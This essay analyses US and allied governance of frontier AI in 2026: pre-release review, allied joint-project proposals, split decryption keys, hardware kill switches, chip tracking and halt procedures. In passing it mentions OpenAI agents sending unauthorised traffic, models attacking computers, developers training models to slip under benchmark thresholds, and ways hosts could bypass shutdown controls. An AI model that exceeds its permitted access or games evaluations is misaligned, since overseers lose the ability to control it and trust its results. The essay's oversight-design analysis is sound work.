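Ten days before the shutdown, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and security. It called for a secret benchmark to measure how good new models are at hacking, and a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to them (Lemon, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Is Strategic, Not Merely Deregulatory*). Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the benchmark would still be the foundation of any workable mandatory system.

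The practice soon resembled licensing. On 26 June OpenAI launched its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general release but limited the launch at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market.

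In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to a framework for the government to review AI models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the framework exempted open-weight models, although officials were considering whether to include them.

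Critics on both left and right call this a licensing regime, and many of them accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic also accepts this, but wants a public process set by statute. The secrecy is harder to defend than the power to stop a model. Some details of the benchmark must stay hidden so that developers don't train their models to pass it, but that doesn't justify hiding who decides or how a company can appeal. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that a president could use the system to favour friendly companies or give one political party early access before an election.

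The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). American developers therefore still did not legally need a licence to launch a leading model, but launching one against Washington's wishes would have been a serious risk.

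### British testers wait their turn

These reviews affected Britain in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American testing was done. The White House reportedly reversed the request in October.

A company that followed the September request would have postponed the kind of pre-launch testing that the institute did on Fable 5. If the company then launched its model as soon as the Americans had finished, the British would have been testing a model already in public use, and a serious discovery might have meant another recall. The institute would also have lost the chance to warn British banks and hospitals what the model could do before its release.

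Washington could reasonably want to test the models first, because they can find weaknesses in American government systems and each extra organisation with early access is another possible source of leaks. But making the British wait loses some of the benefit of having a second team test them. If each team found a dangerous flaw 80% of the time and they searched independently, both would miss it only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for one team alone. American and British testers probably share too many methods to do quite that well, but two teams should still find more flaws than one team would.

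Early testing did resume. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November. But Britain still had no right to test. As with atomic information in 1943, its specialists could contribute only when Washington allowed it, and the institute could not stop an American release even if it found a fault.

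### The Pentagon's fear of its own supplier

The US government has had the same worry about relying on Anthropic that allies have about relying on the United States. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth announced that companies using its models could no longer do business with the Pentagon.

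A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

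The majority is right to worry that a company that trains and updates a model can change what it will do, and that a military customer might discover a new refusal only during an operation. But every AI developer has that ability, so the majority's reasoning could disqualify any of them. Anthropic stood out because it had publicly stated which uses it objected to, and a customer can plan around a stated limit more easily than a hidden one. If other suppliers respond to the ruling by keeping quiet about their limits, the Pentagon will know less about the models it depends on.

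The Pentagon also had remedies that no ally has. It could switch to another American developer, and the US government could order Anthropic to shut down a model, as it did in June. A European defence ministry that distrusts an American supplier can also switch, but if it chooses another American company, the Commerce Department can cut off that supply too.

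## Proposals for an allied frontier AI project

After the June 2026 shutdown, allied governments asked Washington for better access to American models. Several researchers had already proposed that allies jointly own the project that trains the models. Most of these researchers have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially every economically useful task a person can, more cheaply. No group of governments has adopted any of these proposals, though seven European states began a smaller effort in December 2026.

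### Intelsat's two bargains

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites, and none of its allies could launch one. It still built the first global satellite network jointly. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history from a research institute that studies advanced AI, Washington wanted a quick victory in the space race, influence in developing countries, and to keep the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly. In August 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to found Intelsat. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

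Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

On fourteen important matters, however, the United States also needed support from other members with 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so it needed some European votes. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could delay a launch for two months, but not prevent it if the other three countries sided with Washington. Germany's block on Typhoon sales to Saudi Arabia had no such time limit. In practice,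 Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They accepted the American terms partly because the interim agreements obliged the United States to hold new talks later, when everyone expected its lead to have shrunk. Those talks opened in 1969, and the members agreed on a final text in 1971 that took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, so the United States could no longer win a simple majority alone. It also ended COMSAT's management after a transition and made it easier for countries to set up regional systems.

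While they waited, the allies got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. They had much less influence over early choices such as the type of satellite, and the US government got the design it wanted. Waiting suited them because the US lead was likely to shrink. Britain's bargaining position on the atomic bomb weakened over time, since it had less to offer in 1943 than in 1941. An ally negotiating over AI has to guess whether waiting would strengthen or weaken its position.

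### Nine founders and 52% of the shares

The philosopher William MacAskill adapted Intelsat's rules to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders of his "Intelsat for AGI" would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, four countries that are important in making advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important, but MacAskill would leave it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The project would pay one or more AI companies to train its models, and its members would ban frontier training runs anywhere else.

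| Who holds the shares | Share of equity | Do the shares carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing with the project | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Yes for countries, no for companies |

Votes are in proportion to equity, and the United States would hold at least 52%. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so it could make all of them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision, and so could any four founders. Four average-sized founders other than the United States would together own only 7.5% of the project.

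Passing a major decision is harder. If every share carries a vote, the United States needs nearly 15 percentage points from other members to reach two-thirds. The eight other founders have exactly 15, so all nine founders together have 67%, just over the threshold. If one average-sized founder disagreed, the rest would need votes from members that are not founders.

If companies bought the whole 23%, only the other 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%. The United States would then pass the two-thirds test on its own, and only the requirement on the number of founders would restrain it. The same could be true before anyone buys any of the 23%, unless unsold shares count towards the total.

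It is also unclear who would vote the 10% share reserved for countries in good standing. MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that obey the rules but are not members may get profits without votes. In that case, the United States would reach two-thirds of the votes once companies held just 12 points.

The founders' test is therefore the allies' main protection under the voting rules, but the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves it out. The draft requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, so the eight smaller founders could block one only with more than 18 points from other members. The omission may be an oversight in what MacAskill calls work in progress, but a government that joined based on the summary would want the test restored.

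The definition of a major decision matters as much as the threshold. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes choosing the AI company, limiting the values a model may follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. It does not include starting or pausing a training run. The United States would presumably make those decisions by ordinary vote, within a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved. Allies would have more say over what happens to a finished model than over whether to train it. However, MacAskill would also give founders some physical control through switches in the data centres and divided model weights.

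Like Intelsat's founders, the members would start with interim terms, but they would have to negotiate permanent ones within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's allies waited about five years for new talks, while the allies in MacAskill's proposal might wait nearly twenty. If AGI gave the United States a lasting advantage, they would also have lost most of their leverage by then. A fixed date a few years after signing would be safer for them.

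### Washington decides after consulting

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) doubts that the United States would accept formal votes. He considers consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution, and thinks each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects a realistic partnership would bring together the US government, its allies and leading AI companies, with Washington notifying and consulting the others but making the final decision alone.

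His main model is the F-35 programme, with its tiers of partners. The AI partnership would similarly have private contractors from several countries. It would first order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because existing customers would already have claimed the current one. It would then build a pilot data centre and train one frontier model. If that went well, the partners would pay for a larger data centre and model. Eventually chipmakers might sell their best chips first, or only, to the partnership, and private developers would then have to join it or build smaller models.

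Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he does not expect them to settle the debate.

Allies could not outvote Washington, but they could negotiate terms before joining, and complain or leave afterwards. Belfield thinks the threat of allies leaving would force the United States to keep most of them reasonably satisfied. The F-35 programme gives mixed support for this. Britain's threat to leave won it some assurances, but Turkey lost its place because the Pentagon could replace the parts it made. An ally whose contribution nobody can replace, such as the Netherlands, would have more leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

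How members access the model could matter more to them than how they are consulted. Belfield suggests that the partnership could either give users in member countries hosted access or send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. With hosted access, Washington could cut off an ally as easily as it cut off Anthropic's customers. A German licensee that held the weights could keep running its copy after a dispute, although monitors would check that it did not pass them on or modify the model dangerously. Germany would then have considerable operational independence even if it had no vote.

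### Building without the United States

Allies could also leave the United States out. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for this on behalf of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but not enough to compete alone. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists. The paper estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

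The partners would pool their computers, researchers and specialised data in a few core facilities. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter statement of the case, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Countries would share the cost of training, then each run the model themselves. If every member got a copy of the weights, no partner could cut off another's working model. But Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to choose between licensing the model, running it centrally and releasing it openly. Running it centrally would give whoever hosted the computers a new off-switch.

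The United States would still have some power over such a project because, as the blueprint acknowledges, the partners would depend on American chips. Chips already in European data centres would keep working after an embargo, so Washington could more easily slow the training of new models than stop the use of existing ones.

The partnership's biggest problem may be money. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computers for it about $20.6 billion, though they urged caution about such figures. Anthropic's recent computing agreements alone are worth many times as much. A company also needs computers to serve its customers, so the comparison is not exact, but keeping up probably now costs far more than the group projected.

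They answer first that success doesn't depend only on money, since DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the leading models while spending less. Their second answer, which is stronger, is that a project that never reached the frontier would still train people, build infrastructure and give its members bargaining power. They also note that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people such as a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California, and it doesn't show how many would go home.

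Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China individually but can preserve meaningful technological choice by working together. Some have begun to do so. Seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris on 2 December 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). It is planned as an open, non-profit laboratory to explore new designs, such as models of the physical world. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Canada is also joining Europe's supercomputer programme, according to McLauchlan's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (2026).

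The European laboratory is due to have 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, fewer than half the 24,000 in Jupiter, a German supercomputer that was already running in 2025. This is a sensible amount for testing new ideas but far too little to match the largest American training runs.

### A CERN, a consortium or a company

People often call an international AI project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments created CERN because accelerators had become too expensive for any one country. They then added bigger machines one at a time. Belfield likes this gradual approach but thinks the comparison fails on security, because CERN's physics has little military use, while a stolen frontier model could be very useful to an enemy.

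CERN's voting rule, which gives each member state one vote on its council, would also be hard to copy. If the nine founders of MacAskill's project used that rule, the other eight could outvote the United States even if it had paid more than half the cost. The rule would protect small allies well, so Washington would probably refuse it.

More ambitious versions would allow only a single consortium to train frontier models anywhere in the world. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, observes that founding a joint laboratory would not by itself stop companies or governments from running rival projects. A monopoly would require a binding agreement among all countries capable of building such models, and he sees little political will for one.

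Bostrom prefers a model closer to what already exists. One or more AI companies, probably American, would encourage people, pension funds and governments around the world to buy their shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign investors to sell. It could still make safety rules, block a product and shut down development until a company met its standards.

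Foreign governments would have weaker powers. They could vote their shares, regulate the company's products at home, lobby Washington and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory. Their votes might have little effect. Bostrom describes how a company could separate profits from control by giving some shares one vote and others 1,000. If just 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each, their owners would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread voting rights widely, but a company's founders might disagree.

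Share ownership would give allies some of the profits and a voice at company meetings. It would not have helped them much in June 2026, because foreign shareholders could not have overruled the Commerce Department.

### Who tests, who halts and who pays

The proposals say much more about votes and money than about safety duties.

| Design | Who tests the models | Who can halt training | Who pays for accidents |
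|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Requires extensive testing but names no tester | The United States by ordinary vote, and founders through switches in the data centres | Silent |
| Belfield's partnership | The project itself, with a possible role for government testing institutes | Washington, while allies can only withdraw support | Silent |
| CERN-like laboratory or single consortium | The CERN comparison doesn't settle it | The CERN comparison doesn't settle it | The CERN comparison doesn't settle it |
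| Multinational blueprint | Silent | Silent, though appointed managers would run the project | Silent |
| Open global investment | The host government sets standards and monitoring procedures | The host government or the company | Silent |

Leaving the tester unnamed could cause trouble early on. The recent dispute over whether British testers must wait for American ones might recur in a joint project before every release, and the partner whose staff tested first would have the best evidence for or against going ahead. The founders could avoid this by giving at least two national institutes access at the same time.

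Liability matters most where governments own the project. People harmed by a private company can usually sue it, though they may not be fully compensated if it runs out of money. International organisations often have immunity from national courts, so victims of an AI accident might have nobody to sue unless the treaty provided for claims. The founders could divide the cost of compensation according to MacAskill's shares, with the United States paying 52% and an average smaller founder just under 2%. But a founder that had voted against releasing the model would probably object to paying anything.

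### Objections and replies

Critics of joint projects expect them to be slow. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) replies that allies need influence over only a small number of decisions, and that the United States can run the project day to day. The voting rule would also help. In the kind of model that Sah and Stiglitz used, if each of nine partners independently approved 80% of sound proposals, a unanimity rule would pass only 13% of them. A rule requiring approval from the United States and any five of the other eight would pass about 75%, provided the proposals also had the necessary votes by share. If each partner mistakenly approved 20% of unsound proposals, the second rule would pass about one in 500 of them.

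Once they had a treaty, the partners might therefore decide fairly quickly, but getting the treaty would take longer. Intelsat needed two years from the American law to the interim agreements, which was quick by diplomatic standards. The GCAP fighter partners took more than two and a half years to go from their treaty to a full development contract. Bostrom considers avoiding such delays a major advantage of his own plan, since investors can buy shares under existing company law.

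Leaks are a second worry, one that Belfield says calls to mind the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. Belfield replies that many atomic spies were American, and that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. He would put the data centres in the United States, under the protection of its security services. Staff might need intrusive background checks and have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, which Belfield admits would make it harder to recruit and keep them. Bostrom thinks a laboratory that recruited from all over the world would be even harder to protect. Belfield's arrangement would probably be safer from spies, but it would put all the computers in the United States, the country that allies most want protection from.

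A single project could also give a few people enormous power. MacAskill argues that each member would fear the others and insist on checks, so a coalition would be less likely to slide into dictatorship than one country acting alone. Belfield adds that having so many partners would make it hard for a government to plan a surprise attack in secret. Bostrom would divide power between a company and a government so each could restrain the other. MacAskill is not fully persuaded by his own argument, and he lists concentration of power among his main doubts about an international project compared with well-regulated private companies. His doubt seems justified, because the allies could check only the decisions on the major list, and the United States could do a great deal through ordinary decisions.

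The last objection is that the United States has no need to share. MacAskill and Belfield both answer that allies can contribute money, researchers and, above all, the supply chain for chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or build a rival project. MacAskill concedes that many of these threats are far from what governments would consider today, but expects that to change if leaders come to believe AGI is close. Belfield doubts that a rival project would be fully credible, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China.

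Washington has shared control before, in Intelsat, without much pressure from its allies. But it wanted to impress developing countries, and it needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory. In 2026 it brought the European Union into Pax Silica without promising access to American models, let alone a vote over them. MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, much as the Europeans negotiated as a bloc in 1964. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could offer or withhold equipment that American companies cannot yet replace.

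## Building a shared stop into an AI project

An ally's vote has little effect if the country that houses the computers can ignore it. William MacAskill's plan for Forethought therefore adds two physical controls to the votes. The founding states would divide up what is needed to decrypt the model weights, and all their leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Half the computing power would be in the United States, and MacAskill wants both controls in case the US government seizes the data centres once the project has built AGI.

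### What a stop can reach

How well such controls work depends on what the partners are trying to stop.

| Target | What stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Cutting the power, or refusing the chips permission to continue | The host keeps the last saved version and resumes later |
| A running model | Shutting down the computers that serve it | Another copy is running somewhere else |
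| Stored weights | Refusing to decrypt them | Somebody has kept an unencrypted copy |
| Copies already released | Nothing reliable | Anyone with enough chips can run them |

A large training run is the easiest part of an AI project to stop, because it uses thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for weeks or months. Developers save the weights regularly, so a halt loses little work. After partners release a model's weights, they can't recall it, and could only restrict chips to make it harder to run at scale. The vote on releasing weights therefore deserves more care than any vote that a switch could reverse.

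### How to split a key

A project can encrypt its weights with a key, which is a very large number, and then split the key among several holders so that a set number of them must cooperate to recover it. This is called threshold key sharing. It uses secret sharing, a simple method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is 7, and Britain, Canada and Japan want any two of them to be able to recover it. They use a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, say 3, so its equation is y = 7 + 3x. Britain gets the point (1, 10), Canada gets (2, 13) and Japan gets (3, 16). If Britain and Japan combine their points, y rises by 6 when x rises by 2, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from Britain's point to x = 0 gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7.

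Britain can't work out the key alone, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If the slope were 5, the key would be 5, and if the slope were 1, it would be 9. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so one share reveals nothing about the key. For a higher threshold, they replace the line with a curve, such as a parabola if three shares are needed or a more complicated curve if six are.

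Any partner that created the key alone would know it, so the partners would have to generate it jointly, using a method that keeps anyone from seeing the whole key.

### Six founders out of nine

MacAskill would require two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Any four could block decryption, because the other five would be one key share short. Up to three founders could lose their shares without locking everyone out. By contrast, the United States alone holds the codes for the permissive action links on its nuclear weapons.

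Any six of the nine founders could decrypt the model, whatever their voting shares. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 exclude the United States, so the other founders could decrypt the model without American consent. They would also have half the project's computers to run it on. They would have no right to do this under the treaty, which requires two-thirds of the votes, because the United States holds 52%.

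Washington would probably notice this and ask for a different lock. The project could divide the key into two parts, give one to the United States, and split the other so that any five of the eight other founders could recover it. Decryption would still take six founders, and any four allies could still block it. But the United States could now block it alone, locking its partners out of a model they had helped pay for.

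### Running weights can be copied

Splitting the key protects weights only while they are in storage. To run a model, the computers have to decrypt its weights, and whoever controls the machines could then copy them. Training is a bigger problem, because the weights first come into existence on the host's computers, and the host could save a copy before anyone encrypts them. It could then use that copy even if its partners refused to supply their shares of the key. MacAskill proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

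The main technical answer is confidential computing, which runs a program inside a protected part of the hardware that even the computer's operator should not be able to read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a recent generation of AI chips. The chip starts up in a protected state, encrypts its links to the main processor and to other chips, and produces a signed report of its condition that an outsider can check remotely. In a joint project, founders could release their shares of the key only to machines whose reports showed the approved software.

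This has improved quickly. As recently as April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* named the lack of support for several chips working together as the central limitation. The Blackwell system covers several linked chips, though frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. The slowdown is modest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that it is under 7% when running a small model and almost none for a larger one. But protection has to cover more than answering users' questions, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for equivalent safeguards when developers fine-tune a model after its main training.

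The protection is weakest against the host, the partner the allies would worry about most. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that weights sit unencrypted in the chip's own memory while the model runs, because decrypting them at every step would be far too slow. Access rules keep other software from reading them. The *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* survey adds that designers have given up resistance to physical attack for speed, so users must trust whoever houses the hardware. A government with the machines on its own soil would have plenty of time to take one apart. The signed reports also rely on secret keys built into the chip at manufacture, so allies would have to trust an American chip designer to help them detect violations by the American government.

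Random inspections would be much better at detecting a large secret training programme than at preventing the theft of a model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests testing a random sample of security devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and taking detailed images of at least some of them. If a secret programme relied on 1,000 doctored devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. But a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model, and the chance of picking that one is 0.1%.

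Confidential computing would probably stop a curious technician and many hackers, but not a determined host government. Permanent inspectors from several founders would make a theft harder to hide, and Ansari rates on-site inspection as possible with today's technology. The allies might then find out that the host had copied the weights, though they could not get them back.

### Switches in the data centres

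MacAskill doesn't say whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. If one founder could, the project would be fragile. If each of the nine founders had a 1% chance each month of shutting the project down for no good reason, independently of the others, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year would be 66%. Requiring three founders to act in the same month would reduce that to about 0.1%, and three worried allies could still stop the United States.

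Some shutdowns would be deliberate threats. A small founder could use one to demand a better share of the profits or a concession on trade. An elected leader might also shut the project down shortly before an election to please voters, whatever the tests showed. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites polling from September in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused.

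The more basic weakness is that the host can disconnect the switch. If American troops or engineers took over a data centre in Virginia, they could cut the cable from the allied capitals or bypass the circuit it controlled. The switch would work only while the United States allowed it to, which is no use in the case MacAskill has in mind. It would be more useful at sites outside the United States, but there the local government could cut off the electricity without it. Placing half the computers abroad probably protects the allies more than the switches do.

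### Chips that stop unless told to continue

A better design is a dead man's switch, under which a chip stops by itself unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Petrie (2025) proposes this in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, noting that nobody can reliably send an "off" command to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling an essential step in the chip's calculations. To request a licence, a circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of calculations, which runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the step it controls. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip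 loses power, so a thief who unplugs a chip would need a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of a large AI chip.

Several states could share the authority to sign licences the same way they share a decryption key. The number of signatures needed to keep the chips running then determines how many founders must withhold theirs to stop them.

| Signatures needed to continue | Founders who must refuse for the chips to stop |
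|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 1 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 |
| 1 of 9 | 9 |

The top row lets any founder use the threat of stopping the project as leverage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a case in which one state secretly bypasses the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else's. The bottom row removes that danger but lets the United States license itself forever. Requiring six signatures seems a reasonable compromise, since it would take four founders to stop the project. For updates to the rules that the chips enforce, the paper suggests requiring everyone's consent to a change but letting a majority extend the existing rules if talks fail, so that a deadlock would not shut down every data centre.

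A dead man's switch would also stop the chips by accident if the network broke or the signing keys were lost. Petrie suggests keeping backup keys in different countries and issuing licences that last for days, so that staff could carry new licences by hand if necessary. Longer licences make accidental stops less likely but slow down a deliberate one. If a licence has six days left when the founders refuse to renew it, the chips can run for six more days.

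The design also might not hold against a host government. Petrie mainly considers an adversary that is a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend, and he treats a state with physical access to the chips as a harder case. The United States would have that access, and American companies would probably have designed the chips.

None of this is ready to install. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that existing chips might support a weaker version within a year through changes to their built-in software. Ansari says hardware off-switches still need research and development. He calls joint cryptographic control of training runs speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer for what happens when a signatory doesn't reply. He also cites an estimate that usage meters on chips would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years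 to spread widely enough. If off-switches took as long and work began now, they would not be common before about 2032.

### The dispute over tracking chips

Chip controls have already caused a political fight in the United States, though over a milder measure. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. One method times a signal's round trip between the chip and a server in a known place. Light travels about 186 miles in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most about 93 miles away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

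Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, attacked the idea of remote controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. It argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers" and a single point of failure in machines that hospitals and air-traffic systems also use. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in that device. Nvidia also needed to reassure China, one of its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives the week before over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip.

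The bill's supporters replied that Nvidia was attacking something the bill did not contain. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) confirms that the bill would require location checks but not kill switches. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, adds that software could locate a chip to within about 50 miles without seeing its work or slowing it down. The group slightly overstates the bill's protection when it says the bill forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring them, so another law could still require them.

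Nvidia's security argument is strong against remote disabling, since a hacker who stole the signing keys could halt thousands of data centres, but weak against a location check that can't switch anything off. Tracking also looks more feasible than the industry suggested. The industry's trade association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored them, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

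Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help catch smugglers (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The same day, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The act had not become law by 4 December.

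Allies are mainly concerned about how location checks could be used later. A check helps show which chips are in Germany, but it does not let anyone stop a data centre there. If Washington later added expiring licences, it could use that information to disable one country's chips and leave its neighbours' running. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give one government that much power. Sharing the power among several governments would answer the objection, but he finds that nobody has worked out such a scheme in detail.

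### Who may call a halt, and who may end it

The founders would also need rules for using a stop. Klaassen and Frazier write that American lawmakers want AI kill switches, but that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Rozenshtein makes a similar complaint in an essay on the June 2026 order. As Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises it, Washington has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

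A founder can't sensibly call for a halt based on test results it hasn't seen. Each founder's testing institute would need to get the results at the same time as the host's institute, and have enough access to the model to repeat the important tests.

Agreeing on thresholds in advance would reduce disputes. MacAskill's draft treaty requires a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that tie further development to safety measures. The founders could agree, for example, to pause training if a model broke into a well-defended test network without help, and to resume only once its safeguards had passed a second set of attacks. Such a rule is much easier to agree on before anybody knows whose model will trigger it. But a list of thresholds will miss some dangers, and a developer may be tempted to train a model to score just below a threshold.

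Somebody therefore needs the authority to call a halt for an unlisted reason. It would be fairly safe to let a single founder or an independent safety officer call a short halt that ends automatically. If each of the nine founders could call one seven-day halt a year, together they could stop the project for at most nine weeks a year. A longer halt could require a majority of founders, who would have had a week to examine the evidence.

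Restarting needs its own rule, or a temporary halt may become permanent by accident. The June order set no conditions for lifting it. A better rule would require the developer to fix the fault and at least two national institutes to repeat the test that caused the halt. If the institutes disagreed, the older model could stay in service while the new one remained off, which would inconvenience users but leave them with a working system.

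Disputed evidence, like Amazon's findings in June, is the hardest case. Rasser argues that the government needs an orderly process even when the technical argument is sound, because otherwise it is taking one company's word over another's. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency, with safeguards against capture by industry or politicians and new emergency powers proportionate to the danger. He also wants a path towards mutual recognition with allies, presumably so that one country's review would count in another.

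Rasser's agency would be better than a letter late on a Friday afternoon, but it would still be American. A joint project would do better with a small panel of technical experts from several founders. A minority would come from the host, and none from the company that built the model. The panel could order a new test and publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details. The short halt would give it time to do this. The panel might still get the answer wrong, but no single government would be judging its own case.

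### Misuse and runaway systems

Stopping a government from misusing a shared model is a different problem from stopping a model that is behaving dangerously. In the first case, the host government controls the building and will try to keep the machines on, so its partners need a stop it can't easily bypass, such as a licence that expires. The partners can usually take a few days to act, and several of them should have to agree, so that no single partner can use the stop for blackmail.

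If a model is attacking other computers, the host will normally want it off as much as anyone. The host needs to act within minutes, so an engineer on the night shift should be able to cut the power without first consulting six governments. Waiting six days for a licence to expire would take far too long. Someone also has to notice the problem, and a switch would not have helped OpenAI's engineers in 2026 until they understood what their agents' unauthorised traffic meant.

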